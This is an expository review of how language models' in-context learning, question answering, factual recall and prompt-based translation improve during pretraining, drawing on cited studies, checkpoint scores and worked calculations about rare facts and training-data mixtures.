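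The model did not improve on other tasks that require combining rules, so what it learned was narrow. The team also fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of varied exercises that each define a label, term or rule and then ask a question about it. Compared with fine-tuning on the original documents, the exercises raised accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, and by 3.7 points on a set of Yahoo questions. They did not help with the invented language, so progress on one task with new labels or words doesn't guarantee progress on another.

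Both teams tested OLMo-3-7B, and their results show that familiar-label scores can stay stable while a model's in-context learning is still improving. Wen and colleagues found stable scores on ordinary few-shot tasks throughout its pretraining. In the invented language, the question began to control the model's choice between 411 and 600 billion tokens, the model first beat chance at 1.3 trillion, and the released version chooses correctly on 83% of prompts.

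## How do question-answering scores grow?

Question answering covers at least three tasks: finding an answer in a passage, recalling a fact without one, and choosing among the options in an exam. A single fact can serve for all three:

| Task | Prompt, without demonstrations | What pretraining has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Dante was born in Florence and died in Ravenna. In what city was Dante born? | The ability to find the right words in the prompt and copy them |
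| Recall | In what city was Dante born? | The fact itself, stored so that the question brings it back |
| Exam | In what city was Dante born? A. Rome B. Florence C. Pisa D. Siena | The fact, or enough to rule out the other options, and the ability to answer with a letter |

Reading comprehension scores should rise early and then slow down, because reading works in much the same way whatever the passage is about, and almost any text can help a model learn it. A model has to learn facts one by one, and most are rare, so recall should improve slowly for as long as the test includes facts that have not appeared often enough in its training data. Exam scores should stay near chance until the model can handle the format, and then rise with its knowledge.

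### Answering from a passage

HyperCLOVA's reading-comprehension score on KorQuAD barely changed between 56 and 150 billion unique tokens, but those training runs were equally long. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Syntax?*, followed a single model through a much longer training run. They asked it about the grammar of a sentence in the prompt, such as what the subject of "will join" is in "Pierre Vinken will join the board". The questions covered nine grammatical relations, and guessing scored about 29% overall.

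Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints of Baichuan2-7B every 220 billion tokens up to 2.64 trillion, with and without demonstrations. After the first 220 billion tokens, the model was 7 to 18 points above chance on eight of the nine relations. Scores rose by an average of 21.4 points in the first 1.32 trillion tokens and by only 2.9 points in the remaining 1.32 trillion. They conclude that the model learned most of its syntax early and that more tokens may not be the best way to improve it.

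The slowdown looks milder when measured per doubling of tokens. The second half of the run is exactly one doubling, and the model gained 2.9 points in it. There are 2.6 doublings between 220 billion and 1.32 trillion tokens. If the 21.4 points count from chance, the model gained between 1 and 5.5 points per doubling in that stretch, depending on its average at 220 billion, so the later rate may be no lower than the earlier one. Prepositional phrases were an exception, as the model stayed close to chance throughout when it had to decide whether "on my shelf" describes the book or the hiding in "I hide the book on my shelf".

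This experiment also measured the few-shot gain across checkpoints, which few studies have done. On questions about indirect objects ("me" in "John gave me a book"), Baichuan2-7B's gain was clearly negative from 440 billion tokens onward. Zhou and colleagues found that the demonstrations led the model to answer incorrectly with the direct object, which is more common. Only 70 questions cover indirect objects, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but small models from the Falcon and Llama families also relied too much on their demonstrations.

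Parts of the mechanism for reading the prompt also seem to settle late. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examined how OLMo-2-7B looks up facts stated in its prompt, using ten checkpoints from 5 billion tokens onward. Early in pretraining, the model's representation of a question switched from encoding the person the question names to encoding the order in which the prompt mentions people. The model could not yet use this information to find the answer, and the layers involved settled into their final pattern only late in the run.

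### Shrinking a model harms recall first

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, tested reading and recall in the same OPT models, with one demonstration per prompt. These models all processed 300 billion tokens in training. Scores on recall questions fell by more than 5% when model size dropped from 30 to 13 billion parameters. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, even the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored within 5% of the largest one.

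They also pruned four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, which means setting some of the weights to zero. The table shows how much they could prune before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value:

| Task | Demonstrations | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, TriviaQA | 1 | 30% |
| Recall, WebQuestions | 1 | 40% |
| Reading, TriviaQA | 1 | 50% |
| Reading, Natural Questions | 1 | 60% |
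| Reading a passage that contradicts the facts | 1 | 70% |
| Learning to classify lists of numbers | 32 | 60 to 70% |

TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions contains real Google searches. A model can answer ordinary reading tests from memory, but this doesn't work when the passage contradicts known facts, because the expected answer is false outside the prompt. Models could still answer these questions after more pruning than the other reading questions.

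Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs more parameters to store more facts, while one small set of parameters may handle many kinds of learning from context. They did not vary the amount of training text, but a similar argument would apply to it. A passage about Dante can't teach a model where Galileo was born, but it can still improve the model's ability to use information in its context. Evidence for this argument has to come from counting how often facts occur in the training text.

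### Why rare facts make for slow gains

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied several open models. For each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. They called these the relevant documents, though many don't help answer the question. In a sample of 300, a third contained enough information to answer it and another 27% contained something useful.

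Given four demonstrations, BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. On Natural Questions and in the GPT-Neo family, accuracy also rose with the number of relevant documents.

Questions about rare facts were the hardest to answer from memory, but two checks suggest that they are not harder in general. People who could see the background text did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same pattern when the prompt held two demonstrations and the Wikipedia passage with the answer.

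Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of relevant documents directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus, and a second model of the same size on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, which made up about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and changed little on those with few, which both models mostly got wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but that alone would hardly explain why the drop was so much larger for common facts.

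A simple calculation shows how rare facts lead to slow and steady gains. Suppose that a language model learns a fact once it has seen 100 relevant documents, and that a test's questions are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 relevant document to 10,000. That range is 13.3 doublings. Doubling the corpus doubles every count, so the facts that had between 50 and 100 documents now pass the threshold. These facts account for 1/13.3 of the questions, so the score rises by 7.5 points. The next doubling adds another 7.5 points from the facts that originally had between 25 and 50 documents. The score keeps rising at this rate until the rarest facts on the test have 100 documents.

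Real models improve gradually, without a sharp threshold. BLOOM-176B's score rose by at least 30 points over about ten doublings of relevant documents. If the number of documents relevant to each fact grew in proportion to the corpus, doubling the corpus would add about 3 points, and making it five times as large would add about 7. Kandpal and colleagues also expect only small gains from a fivefold increase. They doubt that new sources would help much, because facts that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in others. Across five English corpora, the rank correlations between counts of relevant documents were 0.87 to 0.97.

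This estimate compares different facts at the end of training, which isn't the same as following one model as it processes more text. Another comparison of this type gave a similar rate. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 finished models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, without demonstrations. In the 16 models used for the main analysis, the accuracy of the references followed an S-shaped curve:

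quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. P and S together explained 60% of the variance. In a straight-line fit, quality rises by about 8 points out of 100 when the number of works grows tenfold, or 2.4 points per doubling. The logistic curve implies smaller gains on topics where a model's score is already near the bottom or top of the range.

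### Recall scores during training

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) tracked scores on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and several common-sense tests during the training of four models, but did not state the number of demonstrations. Most scores rose steadily as perplexity fell, up to 1 trillion tokens for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion for those with 33 and 65 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens, although Hoffmann and colleagues' compute-optimal rule suggested only about 200 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model.

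The final scores show how much demonstrations helped with recall. In this table, an arrow points from the zero-shot score to the score with 64 demonstrations, and the few-shot gain is in brackets:

| Model | Tokens processed | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters) | 0.3 trillion | 43.5 → 57.2 (13.7) | 10.1 → 28.2 (18.1) |
| Chinchilla (70 billion) | 1.4 trillion | 55.4 → 64.6 (9.2) | 16.6 → 35.5 (18.9) |
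| LLaMA-7B | 1.0 trillion | 50.0 → 57.6 (7.6) | 16.8 → 26.1 (9.3) |
| LLaMA-13B | 1.0 trillion | 56.6 → 64.0 (7.4) | 20.1 → 31.9 (11.8) |
| LLaMA-33B | 1.4 trillion | 65.1 → 70.4 (5.3) | 24.9 → 36.0 (11.1) |
| LLaMA-65B | 1.4 trillion | 68.2 → 73.0 (4.8) | 23.8 → 39.9 (16.1) |

Demonstrations can't supply the missing facts, because they are about other questions. They can show that the expected answer is a short name or date, which matters under exact match. On TriviaQA, five demonstrations produced most of the gain (6.3 of the 7.6 points for LLaMA-7B). LLaMA models with higher zero-shot scores gained less there, but on Natural Questions the largest LLaMA gained the most. It's therefore unclear whether better recall makes demonstrations more or less useful. The two smaller LLaMA models were trained on the same number of tokens, as were the two larger ones, so neither pair can isolate the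 effect of more text.

Some recall scores level off much earlier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B without demonstrations on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France. In English, the model reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely improved over the next three doublings, up to 1.7 trillion. The choice of facts may explain the plateau. Each fact had to be available in 12 languages, which favours well-known subjects, so the test probably contained few of the rare facts that would have kept the score rising.

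Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of how often facts appear in the corpus and how likely the model is to recall them. But frequency is much less reliable for predicting whether the model knows an individual fact. In English, the best single cut-off was 108 documents. Predicting that the model knows every fact above the cut-off and none below it was right 82% of the time, while predicting that it knows every fact would have been right about 80% of the time.

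### How a model acquires a fact

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies because it is hard to tell from natural text when a model has seen a fact often enough. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, which appeared in many different wordings. The researchers directly tested recall without demonstrations by measuring how well small transformers predicted the attributes in wordings the models had not seen for that person.

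The models learned in three phases:

1. They quickly learned which attributes are common overall, for example which cities appear most often as birthplaces.
2. Their loss then stayed flat at the level of an ideal predictor that knows nothing about any individual.
3. Finally, they learned which attributes belong to which person.

The length of the flat phase was almost proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people, each appears half as often, so each takes about twice as many steps to appear the same number of times. During this phase, the models developed the attention patterns that connect an attribute to a name. When the researchers started a new model with patterns copied from the end of another model's flat phase, the new model had no flat phase.

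Uneven text speeds this up because the model can build its recall mechanism on the few people who appear very often, then use it for everyone else. But it takes longer to learn about people who rarely appear. Zucchet and colleagues found that the best mixture became more uneven as the number of people grew or the training run got shorter. Natural text is also very uneven, which may be why recall of common facts starts early while recall of rare ones keeps improving for so long.

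A model may also need fewer repetitions as it gets further through the tail. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports how many times a transformer has to see a sequence before predicting it with 90% accuracy. For the sequence of rank k, where rank 1 is the most frequent, the number is

n = A × k^(−α)

with α about 0.7 in 12-layer models. Doubling the rank cuts the number of repetitions by 38%. Rarer sequences tend to come up later, so memorization gets faster during training. If facts in real corpora behaved the same way, the fixed threshold of 100 documents in the simple model above would be too pessimistic about rare facts. The law held further into the tail for larger models, so capacity still sets a limit.

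Forgetting offsets some of these gains. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts into pretraining text and found that each exposure taught the model a little, which then partly faded. A rare fact may fade between exposures, so training on more text in which it is equally rare would help less than the total number of exposures suggests. *LMEnt* (2025) also reports that its model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining, with the highest share learned in the last 20,000 steps. Overall recall can therefore change smoothly while the model gains and loses many individual facts.

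A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that current models, including Gemini 3 Pro, store facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from popular ones. They have more trouble recalling the rarer facts, especially when a question differs from the way the fact appeared in training. For these models, more text may help mainly by presenting stored facts in new ways. An earlier extrapolation by Kandpal and colleagues suggested instead that rare facts don't fit into smaller models. It estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

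### Exam scores over 4 trillion tokens

*ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) reports exam scores during training in unusual detail. The developers tested 54 checkpoints of this open 7.4-billion-parameter model, from 0.04 to 4.19 trillion tokens, without any fine-tuning. They kept the test settings fixed, but they don't state the number of demonstrations in their account of these tests, and they don't report zero-shot and few-shot scores separately.

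They averaged groups of five neighbouring checkpoints to reduce noise. The column headings below are the midpoints of these groups, and the brackets show the gain per doubling since the previous column:

| Benchmark | 0.055 trillion tokens | 1.04 trillion | 2.54 trillion | 3.93 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.4 | 48.3 (5.2) | 56.9 (6.7) | 59.5 (4.1) |
| ARC-Challenge | 25.0 | 56.1 (7.3) | 69.7 (10.6) | 75.9 (9.8) |
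| CommonsenseQA | 19.0 | 57.7 (9.1) | 64.3 (5.1) | 67.9 (5.7) |
| OpenBookQA | 24.8 | 60.8 (8.5) | 72.4 (9.0) | 78.8 (10.2) |

By 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92% of its total gain on MMLU. *ZGCM-1* describes the remaining 1.7 trillion tokens as adding only 2.58 points, but the midpoints of the last two groups are 1.4 trillion tokens (0.63 doublings) apart. Between these groups, the gain per trillion tokens was about two thirds lower than in the previous interval, while the gain per doubling was only 38% lower. On the other three tests, the gain per doubling fell only slightly or rose.

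The last rate for MMLU is also uncertain. If the 2.58 points were off by 1 point, the gain per doubling would change by 1.6 points. The developers used 1,425 MMLU questions but only 50 to 200 for each of the other three tests. On OpenBookQA, a single question is worth 2 points, so the slight acceleration there could easily be noise.

The training text also changed. The developers ordered the first trillion tokens, except for code and mathematics, from simple to complex vocabulary. After that, they increased the share of code and mathematics and added specialized reasoning data. The new mixture may partly explain the faster progress on MMLU between 1 and 2.5 trillion tokens. The learning rate was constant, so learning-rate decay can't have boosted the later checkpoints.

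Models of similar size trained on about the same number of tokens can score very differently on the same exam. LLaMA-7B finished training at 1 trillion tokens and scored 35.1% on MMLU with five demonstrations, while ZGCM-1, which has a similar number of parameters, averaged 48.3% around the same point. This 13-point gap is as large as the gain from two or three doublings of ZGCM-1's training tokens. The models differ in training text, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer, and the prompts may differ as well.

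In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which exam questions models improve on late in pretraining. They followed six models from the Pythia, TinyLlama, SmolLM3 and OLMo families, trained on up to 11.1 trillion tokens, and scored the answer options by probability. They also used eight models trained on web pages collected in different years, from 2017 to 2024. If the probability of a question and its answer varies a lot across these eight models, the web probably covers that knowledge less consistently.

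Scores on the variable and stable questions were about the same at the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints. By the end of training, the models scored an average of 7.3 points higher on the variable questions, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. On MMLU and ARC, the gap was still 6.9 points after adjusting for the average probability of the questions, and it appeared in all six models. Over the second half of the checkpoints, scores on the variable questions rose about 0.6 points more per doubling, but this difference was not statistically significant across the four families.

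These results fit the idea that late exam gains come from less common knowledge, but they don't establish it. Su and colleagues measured how much probabilities vary between years, which differs from rarity because a fact can be rare in every year. With stricter controls for difficulty, the average gap over all six benchmarks shrank to 1.4 points.

### Why MMLU can stay near chance for so long

Some fairly large models scored no better than guessing on MMLU. With five demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM scored 25.4% and OPT-30B scored 26.1%. A model that knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 40%. These models therefore either knew almost none of the material MMLU covers or couldn't use what they knew to choose the right letter.

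The second explanation is probably a large part of the answer. PaLM-8B scored 57.9% without demonstrations on the easier half of RACE, a set of four-option reading questions from school exams, so it could sometimes tell a right option from a wrong one. The evidence is more direct for OPT-30B. A version fine-tuned on instructions scored 43.2% on MMLU, also with five demonstrations. Fine-tuning may have taught it some facts, but that probably doesn't account for the whole 17-point gain.

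ZGCM-1's early scores also support this. Around 0.055 trillion tokens, the model was close to chance on every multiple-choice test in the table above, even though the tests differ a lot in difficulty. At about 1 trillion tokens, it still scored only 42.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short description. LLaMA-7B scored 76.1% there without demonstrations after the same number of tokens, despite doing much worse than ZGCM-1 on MMLU. A likely reason for the gap is that Touvron and colleagues ranked the endings by their probability, while the ZGCM-1 checkpoints had to generate a response.

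To answer with a letter, a model has to work out the answer, match it to one of the options, and find the letter that goes with that option. Suppose each step succeeds equally often and independently of the others, and the model guesses whenever one fails. Its score would then be:

| Success rate of each step | Score with four options |
|---|---|
| 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 63% |

A model could therefore improve a lot at each step while its score barely rises. Real steps aren't independent, but the same problem arises whenever an answer requires several abilities.

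Even true-or-false questions can understate a model's knowledge. In Zhou and colleagues' grammar tests, Baichuan2-13B got 52% of them right with demonstrations, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. When it had to fill in the missing words itself, it got 53% exactly right, compared with less than 1% for random answers. A flat MMLU curve in a small training run is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't gaining knowledge. Comparing the probabilities of the full answers, as Su and colleagues did, suits early checkpoints better because the model doesn't have to connect its answer to a letter.

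## How does translation from a prompt grow?

Some language models can translate from a prompt, even though they don't train on millions of sentences paired with their translations as dedicated translation systems do. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the 176-billion-parameter model scored 34.2 BLEU from English into French and 35.4 from French into English after a single demonstration. M2M-100, a dedicated translation system, scored 43.8 and 40.4.

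### How a model can translate without training for it

Some words are the same in Spanish and Italian, so a model can translate them by copying. "Wing", for example, is "ala" in both. Many other pairs start with the same few letters and so often share a token, which the model can copy to begin its answer.

Web text also contains translations by accident, for example in bilingual dictionaries and in theses with abstracts in two languages. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training data of Google's PaLM in pieces of up to 2,048 tokens. They found English alongside another language in 1.4% of the pieces, and at least one sentence with its translation in 0.34%. This came to more than 30 million sentence pairs across 44 languages, and learning to predict the second half of such a pair trains a model to translate.

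A model may also represent a word's meaning in much the same way in every language. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this in EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. In one example, the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace its internal state at that word with the average of states recorded while it translated "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian. The model then answers "moulin", the French for "mill". None of the recorded prompts involved French, so the states must carry the word's meaning separately from the output language. For most language pairs, even at early checkpoints, these transplanted words came out in the right language about as often as in ordinary translation, or more often.

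Representations shared across languages don't always develop smoothly. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) measured how much three small BLOOM models use the same neurons for grammatical features in different languages. The overlap grew steadily in the largest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, but nearly vanished at one late checkpoint in each of the other two. Those checkpoints were also worse at English, so they may have been faulty.

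### Copying comes before translation

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) followed the early stages of this process unusually closely in *Copy First, Translate Later*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. English made up half of the text and each of the other languages 6.25%. They did not deliberately add translations, but a search found matching sentences at rates from 0.24% between Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% between English and Spanish. The matching sentences were not necessarily in the same document.

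The test was to translate single words after five demonstrations, with 100 words for each of the 72 combinations of source and target language. In 77% of the test pairs, the word and its translation shared no tokens. Only 4.4% of the words could be copied unchanged.

| Tokens processed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | Copied a word from the demonstrations in a third of its answers, the highest rate in the run |
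| 7 to 15 billion | Copied either the source word or a word from the demonstrations in about half of its answers or more |
| 9.5 billion | Repeated a word correctly 94% of the time when the task was to repeat it |
| About 11 billion | First translated words that share no tokens with their translations |
| 37 billion (end) | Translated 32.1% of words correctly |

The model's copying first became more precise and then less frequent. Early on, the model often repeated an answer from the demonstrations. After 7.5 billion tokens, it more often repeated the word it was supposed to translate, so it had at least found the right part of the prompt. Shared tokens could also mislead it. For example, it translated the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French as "irréparable" (irreparable). Induction heads probably underlie the copying, since they develop early and also copy earlier tokens.

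The model's ability to translate formed internally before it showed in its answers. Körner and colleagues combined the middle layers of earlier checkpoints with the first and last layers of the finished model. With middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the finished model's accuracy. Much of the later improvement therefore came from the first and last layers, which lead into and out of the shared representations.

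This run was very short, at 37 billion tokens, or about 22 per parameter. Each language other than English contributed only about 2.3 billion tokens, and only about 0.7 billion by the time the first translations without shared tokens appeared. The model was still improving when training stopped. EuroLLM-1.7B, about the same size but trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 61.1% on the same test. That is 29 points more after 6.8 further doublings of the token count, or 4.3 points per doubling. The comparison is imperfect because EuroLLM's developers deliberately included translations in its training text.

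Körner and colleagues expect the 11 billion token figure to change with the training text and the choice of test words, so it is not a general threshold. The model also lost some correct translations during training. It translated 57.8% of the word pairs correctly at some point, but only 32.1% at the end.

Word frequency was a poor predictor of when the model learned a word pair. The frequencies of the source word, its translation, and the two appearing near each other explained only 8.7% of the variance in when the model first translated a pair correctly. The work on TriviaQA showed that recall of facts depends much more on frequency. The difference may arise because shared representations let a model connect two words that rarely or never appeared together in its training data.

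### Language share over 4 trillion tokens

*When Meanings Meet* covers a much longer period, with 26 checkpoints from EuroLLM's full training run. It again tests single-word translation with five demonstrations, but uses only nouns. By the second checkpoint, the model could copy words reliably, and early in training it often copied words it should have translated.

Accuracy then depended on how much of the training text was in each language, and the model did best with the languages that had the most. English made up half of the text for most of the run, Spanish and French about 6% each, Russian and Polish 2 to 3%, and Estonian and Finnish about 1%. The model mostly failed with Welsh and Swahili, which were not in the training text. Cantonese wasn't either, but the model translated it fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin.

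The same total token count can therefore include very different amounts of text in each language. A model must train on 600 billion tokens to see 6 billion in a language that makes up 1% of the text, but only 100 billion if the language makes up 6%. On a chart of accuracy against total tokens, the rarer language's curve would lie 2.6 doublings further to the right, even if the model learned both languages equally well from the same amount of text. Text in one language also helps the model learn others, as with Cantonese, so the real shift may be smaller.

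Accuracy for the languages with smaller shares rose again in the last 10% of training. At that point, the developers switched from translations mostly paired with English to translations that link many languages directly. The researchers think this caused the improvement. But the share of high-quality text such as Wikipedia and books rose from 9% to 34% at the same time, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

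Some of the gains may not reflect better translation. The test accepts only "wife" for the French "femme", so a model that answers "woman" gets no credit, although both are correct. If the model later switches to "wife", its score rises without any improvement in its French. The researchers' examples of such switches come from transplanting internal states, not from comparing checkpoints. In one example, the transplant changed the answer for the French "avocat" from "avocado" to "attorney". Both are correct translations, but the test accepts only "attorney".

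Sentence-translation scores across checkpoints of larger multilingual models are hard to find, partly because few developers have released the checkpoints. The team repeated its word-translation test on Apertus-8B and OLMo-2-7B, translating into English, and the results suggest similar patterns in those models.

### What happens without bilingual text

If accidental translations teach models to translate, removing them should lower the scores. Briakou and colleagues tested this by training smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on about 105 billion tokens each. They replaced the examples with translations, which made up 0.5% of the text, with other bilingual examples in which they had detected no translated sentences.

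The table shows averages for French, German, Spanish and Italian, with and without the translations. Translation into English is scored with BLEU, and translation out of English with chrF, which measures overlap in sequences of characters and so gives credit for partly correct words.

| Model | Direction | Demonstrations | With translations | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Into English | 0 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
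| 1 billion | Into English | 5 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 billion | Out of English | 5 | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| 8 billion | Into English | 0 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion | Into English | 5 | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| 8 billion | Out of English | 5 | 47.7 | 44.7 |

With five demonstrations, the small model lost 40% of its BLEU score when translating into English, and the larger one lost only 10%. Larger models seem able to learn from weaker evidence, such as related words in different languages. The search missed translations shorter than a sentence, so the filtered text probably still contained some, and removing all of them could have a larger effect.

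Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, asked which kind of bilingual text matters. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on 143 billion tokens, half in English and half in French, German or Spanish. Removing all bilingual documents, about 2% of the corpus, lowered the average five-shot score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. They then put back one type of document at a time:

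| Training text | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Full web text | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| Only documents with translations put back | 20.2 |
| Only documents that mix languages without translating put back | 12.4 |

Documents containing translations made up only a seventh of the bilingual text, or roughly 0.3% of the corpus, but they restored most of the translation score. Mixed-language documents were five times as common but helped much less.

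Part of the loss came from answering in the wrong language. When asked to translate from English into German, the model trained without bilingual documents wrote German 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on the full text. Most of its other answers were in English, even though the prompt included five demonstrations. Its German answers were also worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU compared with 17.4. They tended to keep the main point of the sentence but lose details such as "immediately".

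The models' internal representations fit this pattern. Shao and colleagues checked whether a sentence's closest match in the other language was its translation. In the middle of the model, it was 92.5% of the time without bilingual documents in the training data and 93.7% of the time with them. For single words, the rates were 55.1% without them and 68.7% with them. Separate text in each language was apparently enough to match whole sentences, but bilingual text made word matches more accurate. Removing the bilingual documents hardly changed the models' scores on most other tasks, such as common-sense reasoning in each language.

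The result seems to reverse when one language has very little training text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60 billion English tokens and 600 million Chinese ones. Code-switching means changing languages within a text, and their definition includes translations in brackets. When they replaced all documents containing it with single-language documents, accuracy on two Chinese tests fell from 37.9% to 32.8%, and perplexity on Chinese text rose from 40.5 to 66.0.

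The difference in language share may explain the conflict. Shao and colleagues' models were trained on about as much French, German or Spanish as English, so they could learn the second language directly. A model whose training data is only 1% Chinese has to rely more on what it learned from English, and documents that mix the two languages help connect them.

Wang and colleagues then added artificial code-switching by replacing words in English documents with Chinese ones. With 100 million new Chinese tokens, the model's average accuracy on 12 Chinese tests was 43.1%, about the same as the 43.0% it reached with 2 billion extra tokens of ordinary Chinese text. Using a mixture of replaced words and replaced sentences, with 2 billion new tokens, raised accuracy to 45.7%. After fine-tuning on translations, that model also translated better than the one trained on ordinary Chinese text, but the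 experiment doesn't show whether it would have done so from a prompt.

### Sentence translation from 20 to 200 billion tokens

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed BLEU scores across training in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on English web documents and their machine translations into French or Swahili. In standard training, the model processed a document and its translation separately, in random order. The scores below are averages over two test sets, both translation directions and two prompt wordings, with five demonstrations per prompt.

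| Tokens processed | English-French BLEU, standard training | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.03 | |
| 80 billion | 17.79 | 7.9 |
| 120 billion | 19.25 | 2.5 |
| 180 billion | 22.29 | 5.2 |
| 200 billion | 22.43 | 0.9 |

The later rates fluctuate because the intervals are so short. Over the whole range from 80 to 200 billion tokens, the model gained 3.5 points per doubling, less than half the earlier rate. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, so a late reduction can't have raised the last scores.

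The type of training text considerably affects the level of this curve. On the WMT14 news sentences, which both teams used, Huang and colleagues' standard model averaged 16.7 after 120 billion tokens and 19.4 after 180 billion. Shao and colleagues' English-French model, which is about the same size, averaged 27.0 after 143 billion tokens of ordinary web text and 13.7 without the bilingual documents. Different prompts may explain some of the gap between the two teams' models, but machine-translated documents probably also contain fewer accidental translations than ordinary web pages.

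Huang and colleagues also tried placing each document next to its translation. This gave the model practice at translating whole documents, but its BLEU scores fluctuated. It scored higher than the standard model for the first 60 billion tokens, fell to 0.24 at 80 billion, was ahead again at 100 billion, and finished almost 13 points behind.

The model could still process French at 80 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on ordinary tests in both languages was 45.8%, almost the same as the standard model's 45.9%. A matching French passage also helped it predict English text more than it helped the standard model. The failure must therefore have been in producing an answer from this kind of prompt. One possible cause is that the label "French:" was followed by a new line in the paired documents, whereas the evaluation stopped reading the model's answer at the first line break. A model that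 followed the format of its training text would have given an empty answer. Huang and colleagues don't report the model's output, so this is only a guess.

The best results came from training on paired documents, followed by standard training. After 100 billion tokens of paired documents and 20 billion of standard training, the model scored 34.03, compared with 19.25 for standard training alone. Runs with the same final stage scored 29.46 at 80 billion total tokens and 35.77 at 180 billion. Even the 80-billion-token run scored well above standard training at 200 billion.

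The reverse order seems much worse, at 22.34, but the average hides a large effect of the prompt. One version labelled the answer "French:" and the other "French phrase:", with matching labels for English. These are the averages over both directions and test sets at 120 billion tokens:

| Training | "French:" | "French phrase:" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 19.1 | 19.4 | 19.25 |
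| Paired only | 9.3 | 19.2 | 14.23 |
| Standard, then paired | 9.5 | 35.1 | 22.34 |
| Paired, then standard | 34.2 | 33.8 | 34.03 |

With "French phrase:", the two orders did about equally well. Ending with standard training mainly made the model less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The comparison to the single-method runs is also flawed, because both combined runs lowered the learning rate over their last 20 billion tokens, while the single-method runs kept it constant. A lower learning rate alone probably wouldn't add 15 BLEU, but there is no standard run with the same schedule to confirm this.

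For English and Swahili, the average score at 120 billion tokens was 9.07 with standard training, 12.28 with paired documents and 13.18 with paired documents followed by standard training. The reverse order scored only 1.54, and here the score was low with both prompt wordings. The best order improved only translation into Swahili, which rose from 15.5 with standard training to 23.7, while translation into English stayed at 2.6.

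### Direction and metric

The very low scores from Swahili into English are unusual, since models generally translate better into English. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, accuracy was higher into English than out of it, and the gap appeared at about the time the model began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations. A model trained mostly on English text is trained more on writing English than on writing other languages. HyperCLOVA, which was trained mostly on Korean, scored higher into Korean.

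Averaging scores across translation directions can hide differences in how each direction improves. Between 80 and 120 billion tokens, Huang and colleagues' standard model gained 3.7 BLEU from English into French but lost 0.8 BLEU from French into English. Over the next 60 billion tokens, it gained more into English than into French. With only one training run, we can't tell how much of this is chance.

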